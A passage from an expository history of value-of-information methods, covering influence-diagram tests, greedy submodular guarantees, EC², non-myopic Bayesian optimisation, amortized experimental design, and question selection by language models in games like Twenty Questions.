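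After removing one arrow, we may find that another is useless. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's temperature, chooses a ward for him, and later chooses a treatment. The ward determines only the colour of his wristband, and his recovery depends only on his temperature and the treatment. When she chooses the treatment, she remembers his temperature, so she learns nothing more from the wristband and can delete the arrow from it to the treatment. The choice of ward then has no effect on his recovery, so she can also delete the arrow from his temperature to the choice of ward.

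Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson had proved in 2000 that this kind of repeated deletion never removes a useful observation, but not that it finds all the useless ones. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved that if an arrow from a chance variable to a decision survives all the deletions, the observation has positive value for some set of probabilities and utilities. So no test that uses only the arrows can rule out more observations.

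Their theorem covers soluble diagrams, in which the decision maker can find the best rule for each decision without knowing which rules she followed earlier. A diagram is soluble whenever she remembers all her past observations and choices.

Proving the theorem required constructing a problem in which each surviving observation is useful. This is easy with one decision, where a game like calling the coin works. It is harder with two, because the second decision can make up for a mistake in the first. If a player sees the coin before both decisions and only the second has to match it, she gains nothing from seeing it before the first.

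They solve this by making the first decision control what the player learns before the second. In an equivalent game, a coin flip picks envelope 1 or envelope 2, and each envelope holds a card that is equally likely to be red or black. The player opens one envelope, then names an envelope and the colour of its card. She wins 1 if the colour is right and another 1 if she names the envelope the coin picked. If she sees the coin before opening an envelope, she can open the right one and win 2. If she sees it only afterwards, there is a one in two chance that she has already opened the wrong envelope. In that case, her best choice is to name the right envelope and guess the colour, which wins 1.5 on average. Her overall average is 1.75, so seeing the coin earlier is worth 0.25. For longer series of decisions, they link games like this one in a tree.

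Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to AI systems, whose designers may know what a system can observe and affect but not the exact probabilities. In one example, a person suggests actions to an AI agent. The arrow from the suggestion to the agent's action remains after the deletions, so the suggestion can be valuable to the agent as information about the reward. Carey and colleagues describe a recruiter who knows each applicant's gender. If the arrows show that gender has no value for the decision, the recruiter can make the best possible decision without using it.

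The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. For example, if the utility depends only on two choices, the deletions do not remove the arrow from the first choice to the second, but remembering the first choice has no value because the decision maker can choose the best pair in advance.

Worthless observations are harder to identify in diagrams that are not soluble. In an example from Carey and colleagues, the first decision maker sees a coin, and the second sees only the first one's choice. They win 1 if the second choice matches the coin. Seeing the first choice is worth 0.5, because the first decision maker can use it to pass on the result. But the second has to know the first one's rule, since a choice of heads could stand for either side of the coin. Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim published a stronger test for such diagrams in 2020. Carey and colleagues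 proved that one of its conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams, but left open whether the test finds every worthless observation.

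## 2005 to 2011: Guarantees for greedy choice, and proofs of hardness

Influence diagrams gave analysts quick ways to value one observation, but not to choose a good group of them. Brafman (2002) posted *Non myopic Test selection/value of information* to a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in AI, asking for methods of choosing such groups. He was surprised to find only two relevant references, the 1993 paper by Heckerman and colleagues and a 1995 paper on test selection. Both described this kind of selection as a key ability for an expert system.

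### Splitting a chain of variables

Krause and Guestrin introduced the first efficient exact methods in *Optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2005), a conference paper they expanded into a journal article in 2009. The methods work on chains, which are series of variables where each is directly linked only to its neighbours. Hourly temperatures form a chain if, once you know the temperature at ten o'clock, the earlier ones don't help you predict the temperature at eleven.

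Suppose a building is either warm or cold in each of five hours. Both states are equally likely at the start, and each hour's state carries over to the next with probability 0.9. A controller takes some readings, then guesses the state in every hour and scores 1 for each right guess. It knows the state in any hour with a reading. For other hours, its guess is right with probability 0.9 if the nearest reading is one hour away and 0.82 if the nearest is two hours away.

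The score for each hour depends only on the closest reading on each side, so a reading at hour 2 splits the problem into two separate parts, hour 1 and hours 3 to 5. To find the best pair of readings that starts at hour 2, the program needs only the best place for one more reading in hours 3 to 5.

| Earlier reading | Best later reading | Expected right guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Hour 4 | 4.70 |
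| Hour 2 | Hour 4 or 5 | 4.70 |
| Hour 3 | Hour 4 or 5 | 4.62 |
| Hour 4 | Hour 5 | 4.48 |

A greedy method repeatedly adds whichever observation raises the total most. The controller's best single reading is at hour 3, with 4.44 right guesses, so the greedy method starts there and ends up with 4.62. No pair that includes hour 3 does as well as the best pairs, some of which have readings close to it on both sides.

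In general, let L(a, b, k) be the best total reward for the variables between a and b, if the decision maker observes a and b and can make k more observations between them. Then

L(a, b, k) = max{ L(a, b, 0), maxⱼ [ Rⱼ − cⱼ + L(a, j, 0) + L(j, b, k − 1) ] }

where Rⱼ is the reward from variable j when she observes it and cⱼ is the cost of doing so. The stretch from a to j gets no further observations because j is, by definition, the first new one. The program fills in a table for k = 0, then k = 1, and so on. For n variables and k observations it takes roughly kn³/6 evaluations of the reward. To choose 12 of 24 hours, that is about 28,000 evaluations, while there are 2.7 million possible batches.

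Finding the best conditional plan requires a larger table, with a value for every pair of results at a and b. After each new result, the program decides how to divide the remaining observations between the two sides. If readings at eight o'clock and noon agree, a change in between is unlikely and the controller can take readings at other times. If they disagree, a reading at ten helps to show when the change happened. With ten possible temperatures and 12 readings, planning takes about 120 times as much computation as choosing a batch. The sensor does almost none of this computation because it only looks up its next reading time in the finished table.

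### What the chain methods gained

Krause and Guestrin tested the methods on 19 days of temperatures from a sensor network at a research lab in Berkeley. The task was to choose the hours for readings that would leave the least uncertainty about the rest of the day. With readings in fewer than about half of the 24 hours, the optimal methods reduced uncertainty by several percent more than greedy choice or evenly spaced readings. With many readings, the greedy batch was almost identical to the best batch, but the conditional plan's advantage over both grew.

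The second experiment concerned CpG islands, stretches of DNA that tend to lie near the start of genes. A program had to locate the ends of the islands more precisely by asking an expert whether particular bases belonged to one. With six questions, the optimal method's classification error was 25 percent lower than the greedy method's. This is a larger gain, but the data covered only six islands. The two methods also scored similarly on the measure they were maximising, the expected margin between the most probable labelling and the runner-up. The gap in accuracy may therefore be partly due to luck.

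A third task was to label the words of news text by the type of name they belonged to. Three expert labels in a sequence of 50 words raised the accuracy score by more than five percent. One expert label often let the program correct others by itself. For example, when the expert corrected "Simmons" in "P. Simmons", the program corrected "P." This experiment did not include a comparison with greedy choice.

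### Why most other problems are hard

Chains are a narrow class, and Krause and Guestrin proved that the problem becomes much harder just outside it. Their first result is that computing the decision-theoretic value of a given batch of tests is #P-complete, even when the tests are independent of each other given the hypothesis, as in the model that Heckerman and colleagues used for the biopsy. The computation is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and counting them is generally thought to be harder than finding one.

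The proof turns a logic puzzle into a decision problem. The puzzle is to find true-or-false settings that satisfy a list of conditions. Krause and Guestrin construct a hypothesis, some tests and a risky option that is worth taking only if every test is positive. They set the probabilities and utilities so that the value of the whole batch of tests equals the number of solutions, so computing that value would count the solutions. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within some factor of the true value would show whether the value was zero, which would mean the puzzle had no solution.

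Some batches are still easy to value. A simulation can estimate the value to within a small absolute error if the stakes are moderate. The proof uses enormous stakes and payoffs that may occur in only one case in 2ⁿ, where n is the number of tests, so a simulation would almost never encounter them. It also requires a hypothesis with many possible states. The doctor's hypothesis has only two, and her repeated tests are identical, so she can easily value any number of them.

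Choosing the best batch is even harder on polytrees, which are networks with no loops when you ignore the direction of the arrows. Updating probabilities is easy in these networks, but Krause and Guestrin proved that choosing the batch is NP^PP-complete. Such a problem involves searching through a huge number of candidates, and checking each one is itself a counting problem. Finding the best conditional plan is at least as hard.

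Two linked chains are enough to cause the same difficulty, because a reading from one sensor can affect the value of later readings from the other. So the exact method can schedule one temperature sensor, but not two correlated ones. For several sensors, Krause and Guestrin planned one schedule at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeated this until the total stopped improving. They tested the method in a building where a controller set the lamps and blinds according to the occupants' preferences and the cost of energy. With three sensors, one reading a day from each gave results close to those from ten. They estimated that the batteries could last three times as long with little loss. They did not know the best schedule, so the test shows only that the method was good enough for that building.

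### Diminishing returns and the 63 percent guarantee

If finding the best batch is infeasible, the next best option is a fast method whose result is provably not much worse. In *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012, also a 2005 conference paper), Krause and Guestrin gave such a method for the goal of reducing uncertainty.

Their method is greedy choice, and the guarantee comes from a 1978 theorem by George Nemhauser and colleagues about submodular functions. Let F(S) be the value of a set S of observations. Suppose that F is submodular, that adding an observation never lowers it, and that the empty set is worth 0. Let OPT be the value of the best k observations. If the decision maker has chosen S so far, adding all k of the best ones would bring her to at least OPT. By diminishing returns, their separate gains must add up to at least OPT − F(S), so at least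 one of them gains 1/k of that gap or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps,

F(S) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] · OPT > (1 − 1/e) · OPT

where e is about 2.718, so greedy choice always gets at least 63 percent of the best value. With two observations the guarantee is 75 percent.

The greedy method can do that badly. Suppose someone tosses eight coins and covers them. One observation reveals coins 1 to 4, another coins 5 to 8, and a third coins 3 to 6. Each reveals four coins, so the greedy method may start with the third. Either of the others then adds only two more, for a total of six, while the best pair reveals all eight.

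Krause and Guestrin showed that the theorem applies to information gain, the expected fall in entropy, if the observations are independent of each other given the quantities that the decision maker wants to learn. For example, she may want to know the temperature in several rooms from sensors whose errors are independent. The information in a new reading is its entropy given the readings so far, minus the entropy it would still have if she knew the true temperatures. The second term comes from sensor noise and doesn't depend on the other readings. The first never rises as readings accumulate, because they can make the next one easier to predict, so information gain has diminishing returns.

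The argument fails without the condition. In the bet on two covered coins, either coin alone gives 0 bits about whether they match, but the two together give 1 bit. The coins are not independent given that they match, because each then determines the other.

The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimal gain higher than 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. When observations have different costs, a greedy method can choose the one with the highest gain per unit of cost. To keep the 63 percent guarantee, it has to start from every possible set of three observations and keep the best result, which is much slower. A simpler version guarantees half that fraction.

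Their experiments compared information gain with another greedy criterion, which picks the sensor whose reading is hardest to predict. That criterion tends to favour sensors at the edges of a building, where part of their range covers nothing of interest. In the Berkeley lab, five sensors chosen by information gain predicted regional temperatures better than up to 20 chosen by the other criterion. On traffic data from 77 detector stations in the San Francisco Bay area, sensors chosen by the other criterion gave slightly less information than sensors picked at random. A guarantee for greedy choice is therefore useful only if the criterion being maximized suits the task.

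### Bits and utility

For a decision maker, that quantity is expected utility, which need not have diminishing returns even when information gain does. The doctor's repeated tests meet the independence condition, and the table shows the value of two of them for the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6.

| | First test | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the disease | 0.39 bits | 0.20 bits |
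| Expected utility | 0 | 2.08 |

The first test gives the doctor more information, but only the second can change her decision. Krause and Guestrin prove the general point with a similar case. Someone must label an item that is equally likely to be either of two types. A right label earns 1, a wrong one loses 3, and leaving the item unlabelled earns 0. Two independent clues are each right three times in four. Following one clue alone gives an expected gain of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, so a single clue is worthless. If both clues agree, the label they indicate is right nine times in ten, and using it gives an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The clues agree five times in eight, so the pair is worth 0.625 × 0.6 = 0.375.

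The 63 percent guarantee therefore ensures that a greedy batch removes at least 63 percent of the uncertainty, measured in bits, that the best batch of that size could remove, but it sets no minimum on the share of the utility. In some settings, reducing uncertainty also improves decisions. With the normally distributed sources that Liang and colleagues later studied, for example, a lower variance of the target is better for every decision. When there are only a few discrete options, as in most of the doctor's problems, the batch that removes the most uncertainty may not be the one that most improves the decision.

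### Guarantees for conditional plans

The guarantee also compares batches only with other batches. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) covers plans that respond to results, using a stricter form of diminishing returns. An objective is adaptive submodular if the expected gain from an observation never rises as the decision maker sees more results, whatever those results are. The paper proves that when this holds and no observation has a negative expected gain, choosing greedily after each result gets at least 63 percent of the value of the best conditional plan with the same number of observations.

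Whether returns diminish depends on the probabilities. Suppose an engineer is installing sensors that may be faulty, and she wants as many working ones as possible. If each fails independently, seeing one work doesn't change the chance that the next one will. But if they all come from one factory batch that is equally likely to be all good or all faulty, the first sensor has an expected value of 0.5, and the expected value of the second rises to 1 once she sees the first one work.

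Information gain from noisy tests can fail in the same way. If a patient's probability of disease is 0.05, the doctor's test gives about 0.08 bits. A positive result raises the probability to 0.19, which leaves the doctor less certain, so a repeat gives about 0.25 bits. Expected utility fails too. At a probability of 0.6, the test is worth nothing at first, but after a negative result a repeat is worth 5.5.

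Where the property holds, it also saves computation. An observation's gain can only fall as other observations are chosen, so once a program has recomputed one gain, it can skip every observation whose old gain was lower. This made greedy choice 4 to 40 times faster in two sensor problems without changing its choices. Gorry's similar shortcut of setting tests aside was less safe, because their values could rise later.

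The property also lets us check any particular result, because no plan with k more observations can gain more than the sum of the k largest current gains. In the eight-coin example, after a greedy chooser has revealed six coins, the remaining observation adds only two, so no pair can reveal more than eight, which is exactly what the best pair reveals.

Golovin and Krause applied the idea to diagnosis when each disease determines every test result. The aim is to identify the disease with as few tests as possible. A standard greedy method, generalized binary search, picks the test that is expected to rule out the most probability. Earlier proofs had shown that its expected number of tests is at most about ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the rarest disease. With 1,000 equally likely diseases, the factor is about 8. Guaranteeing a factor that grows more slowly than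 the logarithm of the number of diseases is NP-hard.

They also claimed a general theorem of this type for reaching any fixed target at the lowest expected cost, but in 2017 Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama pointed out an error in the proof. Golovin and Krause then replaced the logarithmic factor with its square and left the original bound as an open problem. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) recovered a single logarithm, but it also grew with the number of available items. *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) removed that dependence. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024) gives the guarantee as 4(1 + ln Q), where Q is the target, which matches the original bound up to a constant factor.

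These guarantees don't apply to problems that lack the property. Golovin and Krause describe "treasure hunting" problems, in which groups of items jointly encode the location of a prize. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method for these problems can guarantee a result within a given factor of the optimum, even if that factor is almost as large as the total number of items.

### Tests that are useless on their own

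A doctor usually needs to know only enough to choose the treatment, not the exact disease. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) showed that the usual greedy criteria can do very badly in such cases.

Suppose a patient has one of 100 equally likely diseases, and only the hundredth needs a different treatment. Each disease has its own test. The doctor should run the test for the hundredth disease and stop. Generalized binary search ranks all 100 tests equally, because each is expected to rule out the same amount of probability. If the doctor runs them in order, she will need about 50 on average. The myopic value of information is highest for the hundredth test, since only that test can change the treatment.

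Their second construction defeats the myopic value as well. In medical terms, a patient has one of 1,024 equally likely diseases, each with its own treatment, and one of two equally common blood types. The doctor has three kinds of test:

- A blood test shows the blood type.
- Ten scans each split the diseases into two halves, but a bright result means one half for the first blood type and the other half for the second.
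- A specific test for each disease shows whether the patient has that disease.

She can always identify the disease in 11 tests by using the blood test and the ten scans. But none of these gives her any information about the disease by itself. A specific test raises her chance of naming the right disease from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024, so it has the highest myopic value. If it is negative, she faces the same comparison with one disease fewer. She therefore works through the specific tests one by one and needs about 512 on average. Choosing by information gain leads to the same sequence, because a specific test gives 0.011 bits and each of the others gives none.

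A family of tests now replaces the scan and the blood type from the earlier example. Golovin and colleagues prove that the same failure affects every greedy rule that scores a test only by how it changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The rule's cost relative to the best plan grows as n/log n, where n is the number of possible combinations of disease and blood type, here 2,048.

Their alternative, EC² (equivalence class edge cutting), lists all the possibilities and draws an edge between every two that call for different decisions. The weight of an edge is the product of the probabilities of the two possibilities it connects. A test result cuts an edge if it rules out at least one end, and the method picks the test that is expected to cut the most weight per unit of cost. Once it has cut every edge, all the remaining possibilities call for the same decision.

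In the example, the blood test or any one scan rules out half of the combinations and cuts 75 percent of the edges, while a specific test is expected to cut about 0.3 percent. The method starts with the blood test or a scan, keeps halving what is left, and finishes in 11 tests. It also handles the case of the 100 diseases, because every edge there connects to the hundredth disease. A result that rules out possibilities counts as progress even when the probabilities of the diseases stay the same, so the method does not fail on complementary tests as the other rules do.

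Because the number of edges cut is adaptive submodular, Golovin and colleagues concluded that the expected cost is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is now the probability of the least likely possibility. Their proof used the theorem that turned out to be flawed, but the later bounds should give a guarantee of the same order.

When tests are noisy, the doctor may remain unsure of the disease even after running every test. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that some edges between diseases then remain whichever tests she runs. Golovin and colleagues therefore treat each full set of test results, rather than each disease, as a possibility, and group the sets by the decision she would make after seeing them. She can stop when the missing results could no longer change her decision. Because 20 tests with two results each have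 about a million possible sets of results, they also developed a faster approximation, EffECXtive.

They tested it on an experiment to find which of four theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. A program picked each question based on the earlier answers, and simulated people answered with some randomness. In 1,000 simulations, the approximation identified the right theory more accurately than choosing questions by information gain, which did better than choosing them at random. Choosing by the myopic value of information did significantly worse than choosing at random. A likely reason is that once one theory is well ahead, no single noisy answer can change which theory is ahead, so every question has a value of zero. When the researchers also made the details of each theory uncertain, information gain did marginally better than their method.

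EC² finds a cheap way to reach the decision the doctor would make with all the results. It leaves out part of her original problem, which is whether that decision is worth the cost of the tests. For the patient with a 0.6 probability of disease and two copies of the test available, EC² runs the first and repeats it after a negative result, even at a price of 5 each, when the doctor should treat him without testing.

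## 2012 to 2026: Planning several questions ahead

The full recursion gives the exact value of a first observation, but it is too large to compute for most real problems. Since about 2012, researchers have instead estimated that value, either by simulating possible futures each time a decision comes up or by training a program on simulated futures in advance.

### Simulating long runs of weak evidence

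Kamar and Horvitz (2013), in *Light at the End of the Tunnel*, studied problems in which each observation is almost worthless alone but a long run of them is enough to determine the answer. Their main case was Galaxy Zoo, a website where more than 100,000 volunteers sorted galaxies into six classes, such as spiral and elliptical. Galaxies received 44 votes on average and as many as 93. After each vote, a program had to decide whether to collect another or settle on an answer.

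In each run, the program simulates every vote it could still collect, drawing each one from a model of how people vote. It then draws the galaxy's true class from the probabilities it would hold after those votes, and scores the answer it would have given at each point in the run against that class. Averaging over many runs gives each point a score for stopping there. Working backward from the last vote, the program then sets each point's value to the higher of its stopping score and the value of continuing, which is the average value of the points that could come next minus the cost of a vote.

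The same method works for the patient whose probability of disease is 0.6. Suppose the doctor can run her test twice, at a price of 1 per run, and simulates 1,000 such patients. The table shows the expected counts.

| Results so far | Simulated patients | Diseased | Decide now | Test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| One positive | 620 | 540 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| One negative | 380 | 60 | 88.4 | 92.9 |
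| Two negative | 262 | 6 | 97.7 | – |

The first test has a myopic value of zero, but the simulation shows that testing gains her 0.7. Each run helps estimate the value of stopping at every point along it, so the method needs fewer runs than general planning programs, which have to try each sequence of choices separately. The method also counts the savings from stopping early, unlike the normal approximation for a batch of tests that Horvitz had helped develop.

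On Galaxy Zoo, methods that considered the value of only the next vote did exactly as well as collecting no votes, because no single vote could change the program's first answer. That answer was right about 88 percent of the time, compared with 97.7 percent for the answer based on all the votes. If a right answer is worth $1 and a vote costs 0.01 cents, collecting all the votes costs less than half a cent per galaxy and raises the expected value of the answer by almost ten cents. At that price, the simulation matched the accuracy of the full set with 54 percent of the votes.

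It took about 1.9 seconds of computing, compared with 7.9 seconds for an exact search 16 votes deep. Two general simulation planners stopped too early on many galaxies, even when Kamar and Horvitz gave them more time. This was partly because the probabilities were unreliable after only a few votes, and an overconfident early estimate could end the search. Drawing the true class at the end of each run reduces this problem, because the estimates are most accurate after all the votes have been collected.

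Galaxy Zoo suits the method because the program only has to choose between continuing and stopping. If it could also choose whom to ask, it would need a rule for making that choice inside the simulation. Kamar and Horvitz suggested using a rule from earlier planners but did not test this.

### Rollouts in Bayesian optimisation

Choosing what to observe next is the main difficulty in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the best setting of something expensive to try, such as the temperature for baking a cake. The program keeps a probability model of the score at every setting, in which nearby settings tend to have similar scores, and updates it after each trial. The usual way to choose the next setting x is by its expected improvement:

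EI(x) = E[max(score at x − best score so far, 0)]

This is a one-step value, the average amount Pandora would gain by opening one more box, before subtracting the cost of opening it. If the score at x has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this value equals σ · f((μ − best)/σ), where f is the function in the formula for sampling one alternative.

Suppose a baker has two trials left and her best cake so far scored 50. One of four untried temperatures would give 70 and the others 50, but she has no idea which. Each of the four has an expected improvement of 5. A fifth temperature would score 50, 51, 52 or 53, depending on which of the four is the good one, so its expected improvement is only 1.5. If she follows expected improvement, she tries two of the four and finds the good one half the time, for an average gain of 10. If she tries the fifth temperature first, she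 learns which one to try next and always gains 20.

A rollout can find the better plan. For each candidate, the program simulates a score, updates its model, picks the next setting by expected improvement, and repeats these steps for a fixed number of trials. It runs the whole simulation many times and averages the best score reached. The baker's fifth temperature then has a value of 20, and the other four have a value of 10 each.

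Rollouts take a lot of computation because the program has to search for the best next setting at every simulated step of every run. *Differentiating Policies for Non-Myopic Bayesian Optimization* describes rollouts as the state of the art in 2024 but notes that they were slow at first. One early group could look only two trials ahead, on functions of a single variable. Another looked up to five trials ahead and needed hours on small artificial functions. *Why Non-myopic Bayesian Optimization is Promising and How Far Should We Look-ahead?* (2019) reports that the early algorithms with theoretical guarantees also scaled poorly as they looked further ahead.

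A rollout also underestimates the true multi-step value, because it assumes that the decision maker will choose all her later trials myopically. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (2020) explains that it therefore gives only a lower bound. An earlier method, GLASSES, treats the remaining trials as a batch, which also gives a lower bound because she cannot use the result of one trial to choose the next. BINOCULARS needs even less computation. It finds the best batch for all the remaining trials and runs one trial from it, picked at random.

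The 2020 paper instead builds a tree with a separate next setting for each simulated score. With ten simulated scores per trial, a tree three trials deep has 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 settings to choose, and one five trials deep has 11,111. Earlier methods searched for the best later settings again each time they evaluated a first setting. The "one-shot" method avoids these repeated searches by optimising all the settings in the tree together.

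### Training a policy before the first experiment

Some experiments leave no time for long simulations between steps. For example, a psychologist testing a volunteer has to choose the next question within seconds. Deep Adaptive Design, which Adam Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, does the heavy computation beforehand. It trains a neural network, called a policy, that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment almost instantly.

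The method belongs to Bayesian experimental design, which usually values an experiment by its expected information gain. The traditional approach picks the experiment with the highest gain at each step. *JADAI* (2025) contrasts this incremental gain with the total gain over the whole sequence, which the policies are trained to maximise. Suppose the doctor can make two observations, and her uncertainty about whether her patient has the disease is 0.88 bits. If she maximises the incremental gain, she runs her original test twice and gains 0.53 bits on average. If she maximises the total gain, she checks the blood type and then orders the scan, which together provide all 0.88 bits.

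To train the policy, a program draws a true value θ₀ of the unknown quantity from the prior and simulates a full sequence of experiments, with the network choosing each one. It then draws L other values of θ and computes a score from the history h of experiments and results:

score = ln [ p(h|θ₀) / ((p(h|θ₀) + p(h|θ₁) + … + p(h|θ_L)) / (L + 1)) ]

The score is high if the experiments distinguish the true value from the others, meaning that the results are much more probable under the true value. The average score is a lower bound on the total information gain, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The program repeatedly runs new simulations and adjusts the network to raise the score, without having to compute a posterior distribution.

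Because training rewards the whole sequence, the policy can learn to choose an experiment whose results become useful only later. According to *Active Inference with People* (2026), such a policy can outperform step-by-step design but may work poorly when experiments come from a fixed list, because the method relies on gradients. The policy also depends on the model it was trained on, so *Step-DAD* (2025) keeps updating it as real results arrive.

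*TestBED* (Kerrigan, Hedman and colleagues, 2026) compared the main policy methods on eight tasks, training each for 12 hours on identical hardware. No method was best on every task. On several tasks, a fixed list of experiments chosen in advance did about as well as policies that responded to results, so those tasks cannot show much benefit from adapting or planning ahead. One method, ALINE, is in effect myopic, because its training credits each experiment only with its immediate gain. It did worse than random choice on several tasks, but its myopia may not be the cause, because it also has to choose from a limited set of candidate experiments.

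Kerrigan and colleagues found that giving the network a measure of how far the experiment had progressed made a large difference on a task where the policy must locate hidden sources. The table gives lower bounds on the information gained, in nats. ActionBED is a method that trains for a final decision.

| Method and type of network | Without the step number | With the step number |
|---|---|---|
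| Deep Adaptive Design, attention | 5.7 | 14.3 |
| Deep Adaptive Design, DeepSets | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| ActionBED, attention | 9.4 | 18.6 |
| ActionBED, DeepSets | 9.6 | 15.8 |

The best experiment to run depends on how many remain. With ten experiments, it can be worth using one only to make later ones more useful, but there is no reason to do this with the last one. A myopic rule treats every experiment as the last, so it does not take the number remaining into account.

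### Training for the decision

Information gain can differ from expected utility, as the doctor's repeated tests showed. *Action-BED* (2026) trains the policy together with a second network that takes the final decision. In each simulation, the program draws a true value, the first network chooses the experiments, the second takes an action based on the results, and the program scores that action against the true value. Both networks learn from the score. Because the second network cannot outperform the best possible decision rule, the average score can understate the value of the experiments but not overstate it.

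In the table above, ActionBED with the step number gained more information than Deep Adaptive Design with either type of network, although it was trained for a different goal. Kerrigan and colleagues attribute this partly to a ceiling on Deep Adaptive Design's training score, which cannot exceed ln(L + 1), where L is the number of comparison values. With 2,000 comparison values the ceiling is about 7.6 nats. Both types of network came close to it within the first hour, after which better policies no longer scored higher. Training for the decision did not always give the best decisions either. On a task about how a drug moves through the body, a policy trained on one measure of error made smaller errors on a second measure than a policy trained on that second measure.

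These policies run a fixed number of experiments, but the doctor must decide after every result whether to stop. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) adds a network that estimates the value of continuing with a proposed experiment. This estimate replaces V(e, a) in the recursion, so the experimenter can compare it with the value of stopping now.

### Questions for a language model to ask

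People often give a language model too little information, and the model then has to choose what to ask them. Researchers usually study this with Twenty Questions, in which one player thinks of an item and the other asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify it.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-step method. The program prompts the language model for a varied list of items that could be the answer and removes those that conflict with earlier replies. It then has the model propose several questions and estimate the reply to each question if each item on the list were the answer. For each question, the program computes the uncertainty (entropy) about the reply and the average uncertainty that would remain if the item were known, and it asks the question with the largest difference between the two.

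In the paper's example, the hidden item is a person. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal scores only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because you would have to guess the reply even if you knew who the person was. Earlier methods assumed that the item determines the reply, so they would have scored the two questions about equally.

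With OpenAI's GPT-4o, this approach identified 93 percent of animals, compared with 45 percent when the model made up its own questions and 83 percent for a method that picks the question that splits the list most evenly. Across all models and topics, the average improvement over simple prompting was 37 percentage points. These gains all came from better one-step choices. *BALAR* (2026) also chooses questions greedily, and it has the 63 percent guarantee against the best fixed set of questions if the answers are independent given what the user wants.

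*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead searches a tree of possible questions and replies. The language model proposes three yes-or-no questions, groups the remaining items by the answer each would get, and proposes three follow-up questions for each group, to a depth of three questions. The program gives each question a reward, which is highest when the question splits the items evenly. It adds up the rewards along each path, averages the totals over the possible replies and follow-up questions, and asks whichever of the original three questions has the highest average.

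With GPT-4, the tree search raised the success rate over simple prompting from 50.5 to 71.2 percent on a list of 111 common items. On finding faults in cars and laptops, it raised the rate from 43.7 to 67.3 percent. The full tree used about 9,200 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and a pruned tree used about 4,700. On medical diagnosis, the full tree succeeded in 92.5 percent of cases and the pruned tree in 88.4 percent.

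These comparisons do not separate the effect of looking ahead from the effect of scoring each question better. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues report that their method was already strong when it looked only one question ahead, and that success rose gradually with depth. They stopped at a depth of three for budget reasons. A real plan would also pick the best follow-up question instead of averaging over all of them, but when they tried this, success on the common items fell to 63.7 percent, possibly because taking the maximum favours branches that the simulation happens to overrate.

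Computing a complete plan is impractical for longer lists. *Game of Thought* (2026) reports that building the full tree of questions for 25 items took five to six hours, because the program had to call a language model at each of 3,763 points. Its method therefore searches a few questions ahead and estimates how many more it would need after that.

Most of these methods assume that asking has no downside until the limit is reached, but a real assistant also has to decide whether to ask at all. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) has the model draft an answer and scores it against each possible meaning of the request. The average of these scores, weighted by the probability of each meaning, is the value of answering now. The assistant asks a question only if asking seems to have a higher value.

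### What the extra steps add

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, isolated the effect of looking ahead by training language models that differed only in whether their rewards counted the information from one, two or three questions. The trained models ask questions without any search. A model trained on one-step rewards took 39 seconds to play a game of Twenty Questions, while BED-LLM, which calculates step by step, took 2,376 seconds.

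They first built a task where planning should matter. A patient has one of 32 diseases and one of three contexts. Eight tests are informative in each context, and another test reveals the context but gives no information about the disease. The table shows how often the test results were enough to identify the disease.

| Tests run | Trained on one-step rewards | Trained on two-step rewards |
|---|---|---|
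| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The two-step model learned to query the context first, which made its performance slightly worse at the start but much better later. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap after five tests is large and has a clear cause.

In Twenty Questions, the advantage of training on longer rewards almost disappeared. Over three questions, the model trained on two-step rewards gained 0.012 nats more per question than the one-step model, and the model trained on three-step rewards gained 0.008 more. These are improvements of a few percent, since the one-step model gained about 0.33 nats per question in the main experiments. When the models had to predict other facts about the hidden item, those trained on longer rewards did slightly better after five questions but no better after twenty.

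A separate simulation with GPT-5 suggests that planning ahead helps a little early in the game. Picking the first question for its immediate information left an average of 28.0 possible animals after two questions, compared with 25.8 when the program picked it for its value over both questions. After eight to ten questions, the two methods chose the same question 60 to 70 percent of the time. A yes-or-no question that halves the list is usually available and leaves a list that is easy to halve again, so the question with the most immediate information is often nearly as good as the first question of the best plan.

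Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, compared exact searches one, two and three questions deep that replan after every answer. A correct prediction scored 1, a wrong one scored −1, and abstaining scored 0. On 16 noisy versions of a task like the one with three contexts, searching three questions deep scored 0.037 higher than searching two deep. On 27 tasks made from nine real datasets, the difference was 0.010, which was within the margin of error, and most of it came from the datasets on handwritten digits and wine.

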